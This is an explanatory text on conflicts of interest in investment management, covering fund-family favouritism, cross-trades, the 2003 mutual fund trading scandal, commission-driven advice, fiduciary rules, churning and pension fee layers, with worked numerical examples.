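Accelerated fees arise when a private equity firm sells a company before the company's monitoring contract ends. If a ten-year contract costs $4 million a year and the sale comes after four years, the company may have to pay $24 million for six years of advice it will never receive. The SEC objected that Blackstone and Apollo had not properly disclosed this possibility before investors committed their money. It did not rule that the fees were too high, and a firm that disclosed them in advance could have charged them lawfully.

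### The 2024 ruling and retirement savers

In 2023 the SEC tried to replace case-by-case enforcement with general rules for private funds. The rules would have required advisers to send investors quarterly statements of fees and performance, obtain annual audits and disclose special terms for favoured investors. They would also have restricted some charges and some preferential treatment. In June 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down all the rules in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*. It held that one of the two laws the SEC relied on protects only retail customers, and that the other required the SEC to show how the rules would prevent fraud, which it had not done.

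Private fund managers argued that their clients are large institutions that can negotiate for the information they want. The fee differences that Begenau and Siriwardane found suggest that many of these institutions negotiate badly. The ruling left advisers' fiduciary duty and the ban on fraud in place, so the SEC can still bring cases like those against KKR and Blackstone, though usually only after investors have paid.

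The argument about sophisticated clients weakens as ordinary savers enter the market. US law has long allowed workplace retirement plans to hold private assets, but few employers offered them, partly because they feared lawsuits like the one against Intel. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to make access easier, and the Department of Labor withdrew a statement that had discouraged employers from offering private equity. In March 2026 the department proposed a rule that would protect employers who follow a careful process that includes reviewing fees, liquidity and valuation.

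Workers can usually move their retirement savings on any business day, so a plan needs a daily price for assets that a manager may revalue only once a quarter. Suppose the nurse's $125,000 is in a fund that holds a tenth of its money in private companies, which the manager has valued 5% too high. If she leaves before the manager corrects the price, she takes about $600 from the workers who stay. She would overpay by about the same amount if she were moving her savings into the fund at that price.

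## Favouring some clients over others: fund families and the 2003 trading scandal

A management company usually runs many funds and earns more from some than from others. If it moves a gain from a low-fee fund to a high-fee one, its income rises, although its clients as a group are no better off. Suppose a firm runs a mutual fund that charges 0.5% of assets a year and a hedge fund that charges 2% plus a fifth of profits. A $1 million trading gain adds about $5,000 to the firm's yearly fees if it goes to the mutual fund, but more than $200,000 in the first year if it goes to the hedge fund.

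The firm owes each client a separate duty of loyalty, so it may not harm one to benefit the group. But the harmed client sees only a slightly lower return, which looks like bad luck.

### Helping the funds that earn the most

In *Favoritism in Mutual Fund Families*, Gaspar, Massa and Matos (2006) looked for such transfers among the equity funds of the 50 largest US fund families between 1991 and 2001. They paired a high-fee fund with a low-fee fund from the same family and measured how much better the high-fee fund performed, after adjusting for each fund's investment style. They then measured the same gap for similar pairs drawn from different families. If high-fee funds simply had better managers, the two gaps should have been about equal.

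The performance gap was wider within families by 0.06 percentage points a month, or about 0.7% a year. When the comparison instead paired funds that were doing well that year with funds doing badly, the extra gap was 0.28 points a month, or 3.3% a year. Helping a leading fund makes commercial sense if new money goes mostly to top performers. The effect was concentrated in large families with many funds, which have more opportunities to shift gains between funds.

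A fund family can often decide which of its funds receive shares in a popular initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. This lets it favour some funds over others, because funds that get shares at the offer price usually profit when the price jumps on the first day. The IPO shares held by expensive funds had risen by an average of 44.0% on their first day, compared with 30.6% for those held by cheap funds. The average was 50.5% for funds with good returns that year and 37.2% for funds with poor returns.

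Some of this may be innocent, since a fund that did well in the late 1990s probably bought technology companies, and so did many IPO investors. IPOs also cannot explain most of the performance gap. To put its leading funds 3 percentage points ahead, a family would have to take about 1.5% a year from its weakest funds, and Gaspar and colleagues estimate that IPOs moved only about 0.22%.

In a small fund, however, a few good allocations can greatly improve the track record. The SEC brought a case over the Dreyfus Aggressive Growth Fund, which had received a disproportionate share of popular IPOs. First-day gains on IPOs made up about three-quarters of the fund's return in its first six months, and its assets grew from $2 million to $154 million in a year.

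Later studies disagree about how common favouritism is. *Familial support in the mutual fund performance competition* applied a modified version of the test to newer data and found no subsidy. *ESG favoritism in mutual fund families* (2024) found that families favoured their sustainable funds by around 2% a year, mainly to keep them from underperforming. Return gaps are indirect evidence of favouritism, because a family may also assign its best managers to its most valuable funds.

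### Trades between sister funds

When one fund wants to sell a security that a sister fund wants to buy, the manager can arrange a cross-trade between them without going to the market. Suppose dealers will buy a bond for $99 and sell it for $101. The table shows what each fund gains by trading with its sister fund instead of a dealer.

| Cross-trade price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
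| $100 | $1 | $1 |
| $101 | $2 | $0 |
| $102 | $3 | −$1 |

At $100, both funds save money. At $102, the manager takes a dollar from the buying fund's investors. US law generally bans trades between affiliated funds, but an SEC rule allows them at an independent market price. For securities that trade through dealers, that price is the midpoint between the best independent bid and offer, which is $100 here.

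Eisele, Nefedova and Parise (2016), in *Are Star Funds Really Shining*, examined the prices managers used for trades between sister funds. Earlier researchers had only quarterly holdings, from which they could not tell whether two sister funds had traded with each other or with outsiders. Eisele and colleagues had records of individual share trades from 1999 to 2010. They looked for cases where one manager bought and sold the same quantity of the same share at the same time and price.

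Before regulators tightened supervision in 2004, cross-trades, which are trades between funds in the same family, were priced 0.46 percentage points further from the market price than ordinary trades, a difference of $46,000 on a $10 million trade. By one estimate, cross-trading may have added about 1.7% a year to the returns of star funds, at the expense of the family's least important funds.

Alpha Architect's *Trading out of sight* summarises the later published version, which puts the difference at 0.42 points where monitoring was weak and 0.03 points where it was strong. Cross-trades were four times as likely as ordinary trades to occur at exactly the highest or lowest price of the day. Managers could seldom hit those prices by chance, so some probably chose the price after the day's high and low were known.

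The 2004 rules required every fund to have a chief compliance officer, who typically supervises cross-trades but has little to do with the prices of trades with outsiders. Cross-trades then fell from peaks above 6% of trading to below 1%, and the price difference disappeared. The extra supervision probably wouldn't have changed the prices if managers had already been setting them fairly, though it may have discouraged some honest trades too.

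The savings from honest cross-trades can be large. *Trading By Crossing* estimates that they saved the institutions in its sample $1.9 billion over twelve years. *Cross Trading in the Corporate Bond Market* (Han, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) also finds large savings, and no evidence that bond funds used cross-trades to move returns from low-fee funds to high-fee ones. Cross-trades were especially common when funds had extreme inflows or withdrawals, which is when trading with dealers is likely to be most expensive.

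Most of the bond cross trades have been impossible since 2021, when the SEC adopted a narrow definition of a market quotation, according to WilmerHale's *Long Awaited SEC Proposal Would Restore Fixed-Income Cross Trading for Registered Funds* (2026). In October 2026 the SEC proposed to allow them again. Managers could price these trades at either the value the fund already gives the bond in its NAV or a current price from independent sources. Oversight would pass from the fund's board to its compliance officer. The proposal would extend the rule to bonds valued from observable market data, which leaves managers less room to choose a convenient price than they have with private companies. The public can comment until 14 December 2026, according to PRIA's *SEC Seeks Comments to Keep Fund Fair Play Rule Alive*.

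### Rescuing a fund at another fund's expense

A fund that faces heavy withdrawals may have to sell its holdings quickly at poor prices. Another fund in the same family can prevent this by investing in the fund. In *Conflicting Family Values in Mutual Fund Families*, Bhattacharya, Lee and Pool (2012) studied funds of funds that invest only in their own family's funds. Many pension plans use these funds of funds as the default choice for their members. From 2002 to 2008, the tenth of ordinary funds with the heaviest withdrawals by outside investors received more money from these funds of funds than any other tenth. None of the prospectuses the researchers examined mentioned this support.

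Funds of funds still supported struggling funds in their own family, though less strongly, after allowing for an innocent explanation that managers offered. Many funds of funds keep fixed proportions in shares and bonds, so when share prices fall they have to buy more share funds, which other investors may be leaving. The purchases of struggling funds later performed poorly, while the managers' other purchases did well, so the managers probably didn't buy the struggling funds for their prospects. Support went mainly to funds with temporary withdrawals and illiquid holdings, as we would expect if the aim was to avoid forced sales. Funds of funds that invested in other companies' funds gave no such support.

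Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that the support cost investors in funds of funds about $88 million a month and saved the struggling funds about $107 million. They call the calculation crude, and their lower estimate of the cost is half that. If the nurse's $125,000 were in one of these funds of funds, she would lose about $530 to $1,070 a year.

The family as a whole probably gained, so pooling cash can be efficient. But the fund that supplies the cash insures the others without receiving a premium. Families can avoid this by charging for the help. The SEC has let many of them arrange loans between their funds at an interest rate above what the lender would earn on its cash but below what a bank would charge the borrower, so both funds gain.

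### Hedge funds and retirement menus

Some managers run a mutual fund and a hedge fund at the same time, which is called side-by-side management. Because the hedge fund pays the manager a share of its profits, the manager has a reason to give it the best ideas or let it trade first. Tom Nohel, Ashley Wang and Lu Zheng reported in 2010 that mutual funds with such managers outperformed their peers, and found no evidence of harm to the mutual funds' investors. But in 2018, Diane Del Guercio, Egemen Genç and Hai Tran found that mutual funds with such managers underperformed.

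Selection makes these comparisons difficult, since firms often keep star managers from leaving by letting them start a hedge fund. A talented manager could beat other mutual funds and still shortchange the mutual fund's investors. A more convincing test would compare the prices the two funds paid when the manager bought the same share for both on the same day.

A fund company can also favour its own products when it helps to run a workplace retirement plan. Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2016), in *It Pays to Set the Menu*, examined US plans with a fund company as trustee. Poorly performing funds were less likely to be removed from a plan's menu, and more likely to be added to it, if they belonged to the trustee's own family. Workers did not correct for this by choosing other funds. The trustee's poorly performing funds continued to do badly, which suggests that it did not favour them because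 it knew they would recover.

An employer may accept a few weak funds in return for cheaper record-keeping, which would offset part of the workers' loss. But workers who choose the weak funds would then pay for a discount that benefits everyone in the plan, and some employers have had to defend such menus in court.

### Late trading and market timing

In 2003, investigators found that several large fund companies had let favoured traders take money from ordinary investors. The traders used two methods, both of which depend on US mutual funds normally calculating their prices once a day, at 4 p.m. New York time.

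Late trading means placing an order after 4 p.m. and still receiving that day's price. If a large company announces excellent profits at 4:30, a late trader can buy a fund that holds the company's shares and pay a price set before the news. This is illegal because an order must receive the first price the fund calculates after the order arrives.

Market timing means buying and selling a fund rapidly, often to exploit stale prices. The order arrives before 4 p.m., but the fund's price is out of date. Tokyo's stock exchange closes in the middle of the night in New York, so a US fund that owns Japanese shares might value them at prices about 14 hours old. If US shares rise strongly during the day, Japanese shares will probably rise when Tokyo reopens, and a trader can buy the fund before its price reflects the expected rise. Market timing is not illegal in itself, but a management company commits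 fraud if it tells investors that it prevents market timing but secretly allows some customers to do it.

Suppose a fund has 10 million shares and an NAV of $10.00, which makes $100 million in reported assets. The true value is $10.20 a share, or $102 million. A trader invests $10 million at the stale price and receives 1 million new shares. The fund is now worth $112 million and has 11 million shares, so each is worth

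$112 million / 11 million ≈ $10.18

The existing investors' shares are worth about $101.82 million instead of $102 million. These investors have lost about $182,000 to the trader, a loss economists call dilution. Twenty such trades a year would cost them 3.6% of their savings, even if the portfolio manager made no mistakes in choosing stocks.

### What researchers knew before the scandal

William Goetzmann, Zoran Ivković and Geert Rouwenhorst showed in 2001 that traders could profit from stale prices in international funds. They proposed fair-value pricing, in which a fund uses the day's movements in US markets to estimate what its foreign shares are worth at 4 p.m.

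Eric Zitzewitz estimated in 2003 that timing was costing long-term investors in international funds about 1.1% a year by 2001, and that investors in all funds were losing nearly $5 billion a year. He found that companies with high fees and more insiders on their funds' boards had done less to protect investors. The judgement and risk of error involved in fair-value pricing do not explain why boards with more insiders hesitated longer to use it, although they might have made an honest board hesitate.

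To detect late trading, Zitzewitz compared the money entering a fund each day with market movements after 4 p.m. Traders who obey the rules place their orders before then, so those movements should not affect that day's orders. In 2006 he reported signs of late trading in 39 of 66 fund families. He estimated its cost at about $400 million a year, less than a tenth of his estimate for market timing, which was not illegal in itself.

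### Canary's deals

In September 2003 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, announced a $40 million settlement with Canary Capital Partners, a hedge fund run by Edward Stern. Canary did not admit wrongdoing. According to Spitzer's complaint, Canary had arranged to time funds at Bank of America, Bank One, Janus and Strong. Bank of America also lent Canary money and gave it a trading terminal on which it could enter orders until 6:30 p.m.

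Canary sometimes paid for these privileges with "sticky assets", money that it agreed to leave in the company's other funds. If a trader left $20 million in a fund that charged 0.5%, the management company would earn $100,000 a year. A single trade like the one above would cost the other investors almost twice as much, but the company would bear hardly any of that loss.

Companies that negotiated such terms cannot plausibly claim ignorance. Some insiders also timed funds for themselves, including Strong Capital Management founder Richard Strong and several portfolio managers at Putnam.

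### Penalties and withdrawals

Settlements with fund companies, banks and brokers eventually exceeded $3 billion. These were among the largest in 2003 and 2004:

| Company | Compensation and penalties | Promised fee cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America and FleetBoston | $515 million | $160 million |
| Invesco and AIM | $375 million | $75 million |
| Alliance Capital | $250 million | $350 million |
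| MFS | $225 million | $125 million |
| Janus | $100 million | $125 million |

Spitzer insisted on the fee cuts because he thought boards that had allowed market timing had probably also failed to bargain over fees. The SEC declined to seek such cuts because it did not think setting prices was its job.

Investors also withdrew money from the companies involved. Putnam managed more than $270 billion before the scandal, about $240 billion at the end of 2003 and $189 billion two years later, although share prices rose over the period. Weak performance had already damaged Putnam's reputation, so the scandal does not explain the whole decline. Strong sold its fund business to Wells Fargo. Savers who seldom react to fees did react to news of cheating, but that news came out only after prosecutors had obtained emails and trading records that savers could not have seen.

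Private lawsuits were less effective. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), shareholders of Janus's parent company sued over fund prospectuses that suggested Janus would discourage timing. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the management company was not liable under the main securities fraud rule. The company had been closely involved in preparing the prospectuses, but the Court held that the legally separate fund had made the statements in them.

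### Reforms adopted and dropped

The SEC's most lasting reform was probably the requirement for compliance officers. It also made funds disclose their policies on frequent trading and explain when they use fair-value pricing. Other proposals became weaker or failed:

- In 2004 the SEC proposed a compulsory 2% fee on investors who sold within five days. The final rule of 2005 let each board decide whether to charge a fee, but required brokers to give funds information about the customers behind their orders.
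- A strict cutoff would have required orders to reach the fund or a central processor by 4 p.m., so that a broker could not slip in a late order among earlier ones. Brokers and retirement plans objected that their customers would have to order hours earlier. The SEC proposed the cutoff again in 2022 but left it out of the fund rules it adopted in 2024.
- A rule that most funds have an independent chair and a board with at least 75% independent directors failed after a federal appeals court twice ruled against the SEC.

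Dilution can occur without stale prices or favoured traders, because investors who leave impose trading costs on those who stay. In swing pricing, a fund lowers its price on days of heavy withdrawals so that departing investors bear those costs. The SEC proposed this for institutional money market funds in 2021, but dropped it in 2023 and adopted a mandatory liquidity fee instead. The fund manager Federated Hermes is asking a court to strike down the fee, according to Ropes & Gray's *Investment Management Update* (2026).

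## Commission-driven advice and excessive trading

Many savers choose investments on the recommendation of an adviser who earns more from some products than from others. Brokers in the United States typically receive a commission from the company that supplies the product and charge the client nothing directly, as Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) explain in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*. The client pays for the advice indirectly, through a sales charge, higher yearly expenses or a lower return.

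The table shows typical payments to the brokerage firm when a client puts $10,000 into a fund.

| Payment | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Front load | The fund deducts a sales charge from the deposit and passes most of it to the firm | 5%, or $500, once |
| Trailing commission | The fund pays the firm from its assets for as long as the client stays | 0.25%, or about $25 a year |
| Revenue sharing | The management company pays the firm out of its own profits, often for a place on the firm's recommended list | 0.1%, or about $10 a year |

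The firm passes part of this money to the broker. Index ETFs usually have no load, so a broker who recommends one gives up a share of the $500. A front load also rewards a broker for moving a client from one fund to another, because each purchase can bring a new charge. In May 2026, David Lerner Associates, a New York brokerage, settled SEC charges for $201,600 (InvestmentNews' *David Lerner Associates botches Reg BI compliance, SEC claims* (2026)). The SEC found that the firm had recommended fund switches that made customers pay unnecessary upfront charges (Vigilant's *$201K Reg BI Enforcement Action* (2026)).

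### Sales follow the broker's pay

US funds have to report how much of their loads they pass on to brokers. Using these filings, Christoffersen, Evans and Musto (2013), in *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?*, showed that funds attracted more money when they paid brokers more, particularly when the brokers did not belong to the fund's own company. Each percentage point of load passed to an unaffiliated broker was associated with a return about half a percentage point lower over the next year. Revenue sharing did not predict poor returns, perhaps because it depends less on making a quick sale. Weak funds may have to pay brokers more to attract customers, but those customers still end up in weak funds.

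Daniel Bergstresser, John Chalmers and Peter Tufano asked in 2009 whether brokers provide other benefits that justify their pay. They tested five, according to Value Discipline's *Assessing the Costs and Benefits Of Brokers in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2006), a blog summary of an early draft. Brokers might find funds that savers would overlook, funds with lower non-distribution costs, or funds with better returns. They might also divide savings more sensibly between shares and bonds, or stop clients from making common mistakes. The researchers found little sign of these benefits in data from 1996 to 2004. Except among foreign equity funds, broker-sold funds earned lower risk-adjusted returns than those sold directly, even before deducting distribution costs.

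Bergstresser and colleagues could not rule out benefits that are hard to measure, such as the confidence to invest at all. People who use brokers may also be those who would have done worst on their own. Chalmers and Jonathan Reuter studied what such people do without brokers, using a retirement plan for Oregon's public universities that stopped offering brokers to new members. They reported in 2020 that the new members who would have been most likely to use a broker invested in target-date funds instead, which hold a ready-made mix of shares and bonds for a given retirement year. Brokers' clients had taken about as much risk as they would have in such funds, but earned lower risk-adjusted returns, partly because brokers' fees averaged 0.9% a year. A broker may still help someone who has no good default option.

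### Two bonds that differed only in their interest

Mutual funds differ in so many ways that a broker can nearly always defend a costly one. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, avoided this difficulty by studying reverse convertibles, bonds that pay a high fixed interest rate but may repay the investor in shares if a particular company's share price falls far enough. Banks often issued two of these bonds on the same day, at the same price and with the same repayment terms, but with different interest rates. The bond with the lower rate is a dominated product, since its buyer does worse whatever happens to the share price.

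An earlier version of *Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (Egan 2014) describes two bonds that JPMorgan issued in June 2008, both linked to Microsoft's share price. One paid 11.25% and the other 9%, yet investors bought more than ten times as much of the 9% bond. JPMorgan paid brokers a commission of 2.15% for selling the better bond and 3.09% for the worse one. An investor who put $10,000 into the worse bond received $225 less in interest than the better one would have paid. Of that, $94 went to the higher commission and JPMorgan kept the other $131.

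The full sample covered 3,066 one-year bonds issued between 2008 and 2012, and 142 of them belonged to such matched sets. On average, the dominated bonds paid investors 1.60 percentage points less and brokers 1.12 points more, yet investors bought 16% more of them. If the only problem were that investors failed to shop around, they should have bought more of the better bonds, because anyone who saw both would choose the one with more interest. The issuing bank pays the commission, so investors have no reason of their own to prefer a bond with a higher commission.

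The data show how much of each bond investors bought, but not what each broker offered each client. Some brokers may have had access only to the worse bond, in which case the steering happened when their firm chose what to sell. The market for these bonds is also small, and its buyers are wealthier than most savers. Still, it is hard to see an honest reason to recommend the dominated bond to a client who could have had the other. Some reverse convertibles were poor value even when there was no better version of the same bond. In 2010, Royal Bank of Scotland paid brokers 2.75% to sell a three-month note that could yield at most 2.56%, according to InvestmentNews' *Paging P.T. Barnum* (2010).

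### Undercover audits

Because sales data do not record what advisers tell their clients, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) trained people to pose as clients and sent them to financial advisers in the Boston area for *The Market for Financial Advice*. Some presented a portfolio that chased recent winners, which gives an adviser an excuse to trade. Others presented cheap, well-diversified index funds, which left the adviser little to improve, and others a portfolio with too much money in their employer's shares.

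Advisers encouraged clients who chased returns and tried to move clients with index funds into more expensive active funds. In almost 300 visits, they recommended active funds about half the time and index funds less than 8% of the time. They may have believed in active management, as many advisers who buy the same funds for themselves do, but that does not explain why they encouraged return-chasing.

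Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar published similar audits of life insurance agents in India in 2017. Agents earned much higher commissions on whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings, than on term insurance, which provides only cover. A customer could get the same cover and more savings by buying term insurance and putting the rest of the money in a bank account. Agents still recommended whole life insurance in 60% to 80% of visits, even to customers who needed only the cover. They gave better advice to customers who seemed well informed. They usually agreed with customers who mistakenly thought that whole life suited them, so they also profited from mistakes they had not caused.

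### When disclosure fails

Regulators often respond to conflicts of interest by requiring advisers to disclose them. During a study by Anagol and colleagues in India, the regulator made agents disclose their commissions on one type of policy. Agents then recommended it less often and switched to others with high commissions they did not have to disclose.

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest may make the advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. The experimenters paid some advisers more when the participant's estimate was accurate and others more when it was high, and told only some participants about the conflict.

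| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high estimate, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Participants who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3.35. But advisers exaggerated by a further $4, so disclosure left participants with higher estimates and larger errors. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing it would seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. This pressure was weaker when people could decide in private.

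The advisers in these experiments had no reputation or licence to lose, so the results show that disclosure can backfire, not that it usually does. A more common problem may be that clients never take in the disclosure documents. InvestmentNews' *Most investors want fiduciary advice* (2026) reports that seven in ten affluent US investors believe their financial provider must always act in their best interest, but only 58% of retail investors' assets are in fiduciary relationships.

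### Fiduciary duties and commission bans

A stricter legal duty might improve advice by making it risky to recommend a bad product, or it might just raise the cost of doing business and drive advisers out of the market. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) tested the effect on sales of annuities, which are insurance contracts for retirement savings. Some state courts hold that brokers have a fiduciary duty, while others do not. The researchers compared brokers in neighbouring counties on either side of the borders between these states, and used registered investment advisers, who have the duty everywhere, to control for other differences between the states. Brokers with a fiduciary duty sold annuities with higher risk-adjusted returns.

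Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied a rule on retirement savings advice that the US Department of Labor proposed in 2015. They found that sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on the funds inside them, had been about five times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, but sales of those with high expenses fell by 52%, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. Insurers also offered more low-cost versions. The final rule came out in April 2016, so firms seem to have responded before it was final. Something else may have reduced demand for annuities that year, but it would also have to explain why sales of the expensive ones fell so much more.

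Changing how brokers are paid may help investors more than imposing a fiduciary duty. According to Alpha Architect (2020), Egan's model of the bond market implies that a fiduciary duty would raise investors' returns by 0.05 to 0.21 percentage points, while aligning brokers' incentives with their clients' would raise them by 0.95 to 1.20 points. Boyson, in *The worst of both worlds*, finds that US firms registered as both advisers and brokers appear to charge more and keep many conflicts of interest despite their fiduciary duty.

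The United Kingdom banned commissions on new sales of advised investment products from the end of 2012. Clients now agree a fee with the adviser and pay it directly or out of the investment. A review for the regulator two years later found that sales had moved away from the products that had paid the highest commissions.

Opponents of such bans argue that small savers lose access to advice. Suppose advice costs a firm $600 to provide, whatever the client's wealth. A 5% commission brings in $500 from a client who invests $10,000 and $5,000 from one who invests $100,000, so the richer client helps pay for the poorer one. After a ban, the firm has to charge the poorer client at least $600, or 6% of her savings, and she will probably refuse. The number of UK advisers fell by about a quarter in the year before the ban, and banks largely stopped advising ordinary customers, although stricter qualification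 requirements took effect at the same time. Only about 9% of UK adults received regulated advice in the year to mid-2024.

Chang and Szydlowski (2020), in *The Market for Conflicted Advice*, also question the benefits of a ban. In their model, advisers compete for customers, and banning conflicted fees improves the information customers receive without making them better off. How much savers lose when they no longer have access to advice depends on what the advice was worth. A saver who puts her money in a cheap default fund instead of buying an expensive fund through a broker gains, but one who leaves everything in a bank account for thirty years probably loses more than any commission would have cost.

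### The rules in December 2026

US brokers may still take commissions. Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, and not to put their own interest first. It bans time-limited sales contests tied to particular securities, but generally doesn't require brokers to monitor a customer's account after the recommendation. FINRA brought 44 cases under the regulation in 2025, up from 21 in 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Reg BI Cases Keep Increasing* (2026).

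Courts have struck down stricter federal rules for retirement advice. A federal appeals court rejected the 2016 rule in 2018, and two Texas courts overturned a 2024 replacement. In March 2026, the US Department of Labor (2026) restored a five-part test from 1975 and said it had no plans for a new rule. Under that test, someone is a fiduciary only if, among other things, they give advice regularly. The 2024 rule would also have covered one-time advice to move savings out of a workplace plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). If the nurse changes jobs and a broker recommends moving her $125,000 into an individual account, that single recommendation will often fall outside the test, even though the move may be the largest financial decision of her life.

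The UK ban remains in force. Since April 2026, UK firms have been able to offer "targeted support", in which they suggest a course of action to groups of customers in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person. The regulator hopes this will help savers who cannot afford individual advice.

In the European Union, independent advisers and discretionary portfolio managers may not keep commissions on investments. Other advisers may keep them if they disclose them and the payments improve the service. The European Commission considered a full ban but did not propose one in 2023. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a reform that still allows commissions but adds stricter tests of whether products offer value for money. Its main rules do not yet apply. The Netherlands has a national ban.

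### Churning

Trading too often can be lucrative for a broker who earns a commission on each trade, even when it falls well short of fraud. Daniel Hoechle, Stefan Ruenzi, Nic Schaub and Markus Schmid used the internal accounts of a large Swiss bank, which recorded whether each trade followed an adviser's recommendation. In a 2018 paper, they found that the bank earned more from advised trades than from those that clients made on their own. In related work, they found that advised share trades did worse than independent share trades by the same client, so differences between clients could not explain the gap.

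Churning is illegal, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Ralph Calabro, Jason Konner, and Dimitrios Koutsoubos* (2015) sets out its three elements: the broker controls the account, trades excessively given the customer's objectives, and intends to defraud, which courts generally take to include recklessness. A broker can have control without formal authority if the customer routinely follows the broker's recommendations. One customer in the case was a retired professor who had held his investments for an average of ten years with his previous broker. Calabro made 271 trades in his account in one year. The professor paid almost $300,000 in commissions and fees, and the account fell from about $2 million to about $550,000, mostly because of trading losses.

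Two ratios help show whether trading was excessive. Suppose an account has an average value of $100,000, and in one year the broker buys $600,000 of securities and the customer pays $20,000 in commissions and other costs.

turnover = purchases / average account value = $600,000 / $100,000 = 6

cost-to-equity = yearly costs / average account value = $20,000 / $100,000 = 20%

The broker has in effect replaced the whole portfolio six times. The investments must earn 20% before costs for the customer to break even, and about 28% to match an index fund that returns 8%.

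The turnover measure is often called the Looper formula, after an SEC case from 1958. The White Law Group says lawyers commonly treat a turnover of two as suggestive of excessive trading, four as indicative and six as conclusive. These thresholds come from past cases. FINRA's suitability rule mentions turnover but sets no number, according to the exam-preparation site CertFuel. Regulators also commonly treat a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% as a sign of excessive trading.

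Cost-to-equity is a better test than turnover now that many trades are cheap. If buying and later selling a holding costs 0.1% in total, a turnover of six would cost the customer only 0.6% a year. The customary 20% cost-to-equity threshold is also very generous to brokers. McCann and Luo (2003), in *Churning*, argue that 4% or 5% already indicates excessive trading in a portfolio of ordinary shares with a turnover of two. Costs that high would absorb most of the extra return investors can expect from holding shares instead of cash.

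In June 2026, FINRA expelled the brokerage Reid & Rudiger and barred its two founders from the industry over trading in 20 customer accounts between 2018 and 2023. Customers paid about $2 million in trading costs and lost about $2.7 million, according to Orrick (2026). Turnover reached 17.33. The cost-to-equity ratio reached 111%, which means the worst-affected account would have had to more than double in a year to break even. FINRA also suspended two supervisors who had failed to investigate warning signs.

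FINRA charged Reid & Rudiger under Regulation Best Interest as well as for churning. Under the regulation, a series of recommended trades can be excessive even if the broker did not control the account or intend to defraud anyone. This makes cases easier to prove, but the trading at Reid & Rudiger continued for more than five years, even though the ratios come from records a brokerage firm already holds.

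## Pension trustees, consultants and layers of delegation

Unlike a broker's customer, who at least knows who gives the advice, a member of a traditional pension plan may never learn who invests for her. A board of trustees oversees the plan and hires an investment consultant. The consultant recommends management companies, some of which pass the money on to other managers.

Many pension plans promise benefits based on salary and years of service, so poor returns do not reduce them directly. The employer has to cover any shortfall, and if the employer is a state or city, taxpayers ultimately pay. Members therefore have little reason to watch the trustees closely, and taxpayers rarely know enough to do so.

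### What each layer adds

Each layer passes on a narrower instruction than it received. Suppose a carmaker's workers want safe pensions. The trustees turn this into a target return of 7% a year, and the consultant turns the target into an allocation to shares, bonds and private assets. A manager of US shares is then told to beat an index with a tracking error below 4%. The manager could do so by buying shares in car companies, which would fall just when the employer could least afford to top up the plan.

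The people at each layer also have to look prudent to those above them. Courts judge trustees largely on their process, so documented expert advice protects them even when returns are poor. Consultants would soon have little to charge for if they recommended only a few index funds and a yearly review.

The table adds up the fees for a hypothetical $1 billion plan. The consultant's rate is the average that *Virtual Reality* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) estimates for clients of about that size, and the other rates are assumptions.

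| Layer | Assets | Yearly rate | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees' office and staff | $1,000m | 0.05% | $0.50m |
| Investment consultant | $1,000m | 0.02% | $0.20m |
| Index funds | $200m | 0.05% | $0.10m |
| Active managers of shares and bonds | $700m | 0.45% | $3.15m |
| Private equity fund of funds | $100m | 1.00% | $1.00m |
| Private equity funds inside it | $100m | 2.00% | $2.00m |
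| Total | | | $6.95m |

The total is about 0.7% of assets, before any profit shares. If the plan held only index funds, it would pay $1.2 million, including the office and the consultant. The consultant's fee is small, but the consultant's advice influences whether the plan pays the larger fees.

The fund of funds holds a tenth of the assets but accounts for 43% of the cost, because the plan pays two sets of managers for the same investments. Suppose the underlying companies earn $12 million in a year. The private equity funds take their $2 million fee and a fifth of the remaining $10 million. The fund of funds then takes $1 million and, say, 5% of what is left. The plan keeps $6.65 million, or 55% of what the companies earned. It would have kept $8 million by investing in the private equity funds directly, if it had the staff to choose them and enough money to be accepted as an investor.

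A plan with several managers can also owe a bonus when it has made nothing overall. If it puts $50 million into each of two hedge funds, and one gains 20% while the other loses 20%, it breaks even before fees. The winning manager takes a fifth of the $10 million gain, or $2 million. A single fund holding both portfolios would have earned no bonus. Under a high-water mark, the losing manager takes no bonus until it has made back its loss, so the plan may recover the $2 million, but not if the trustees fire that manager first.

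### Paying for explanations

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry*, argued that pension plan officials hire outside managers to avoid blame as well as to earn returns. In their account, a company treasurer's office that put the whole plan in an index fund would have little work left to justify its staff, while one that picked shares itself would be blamed if they did badly. Hiring outside managers avoids both problems, and a consultant who helps choose them spreads the blame further. Managers therefore compete partly on what the paper calls "schmoozing" and "hand holding", and on having a convincing explanation for poor returns.

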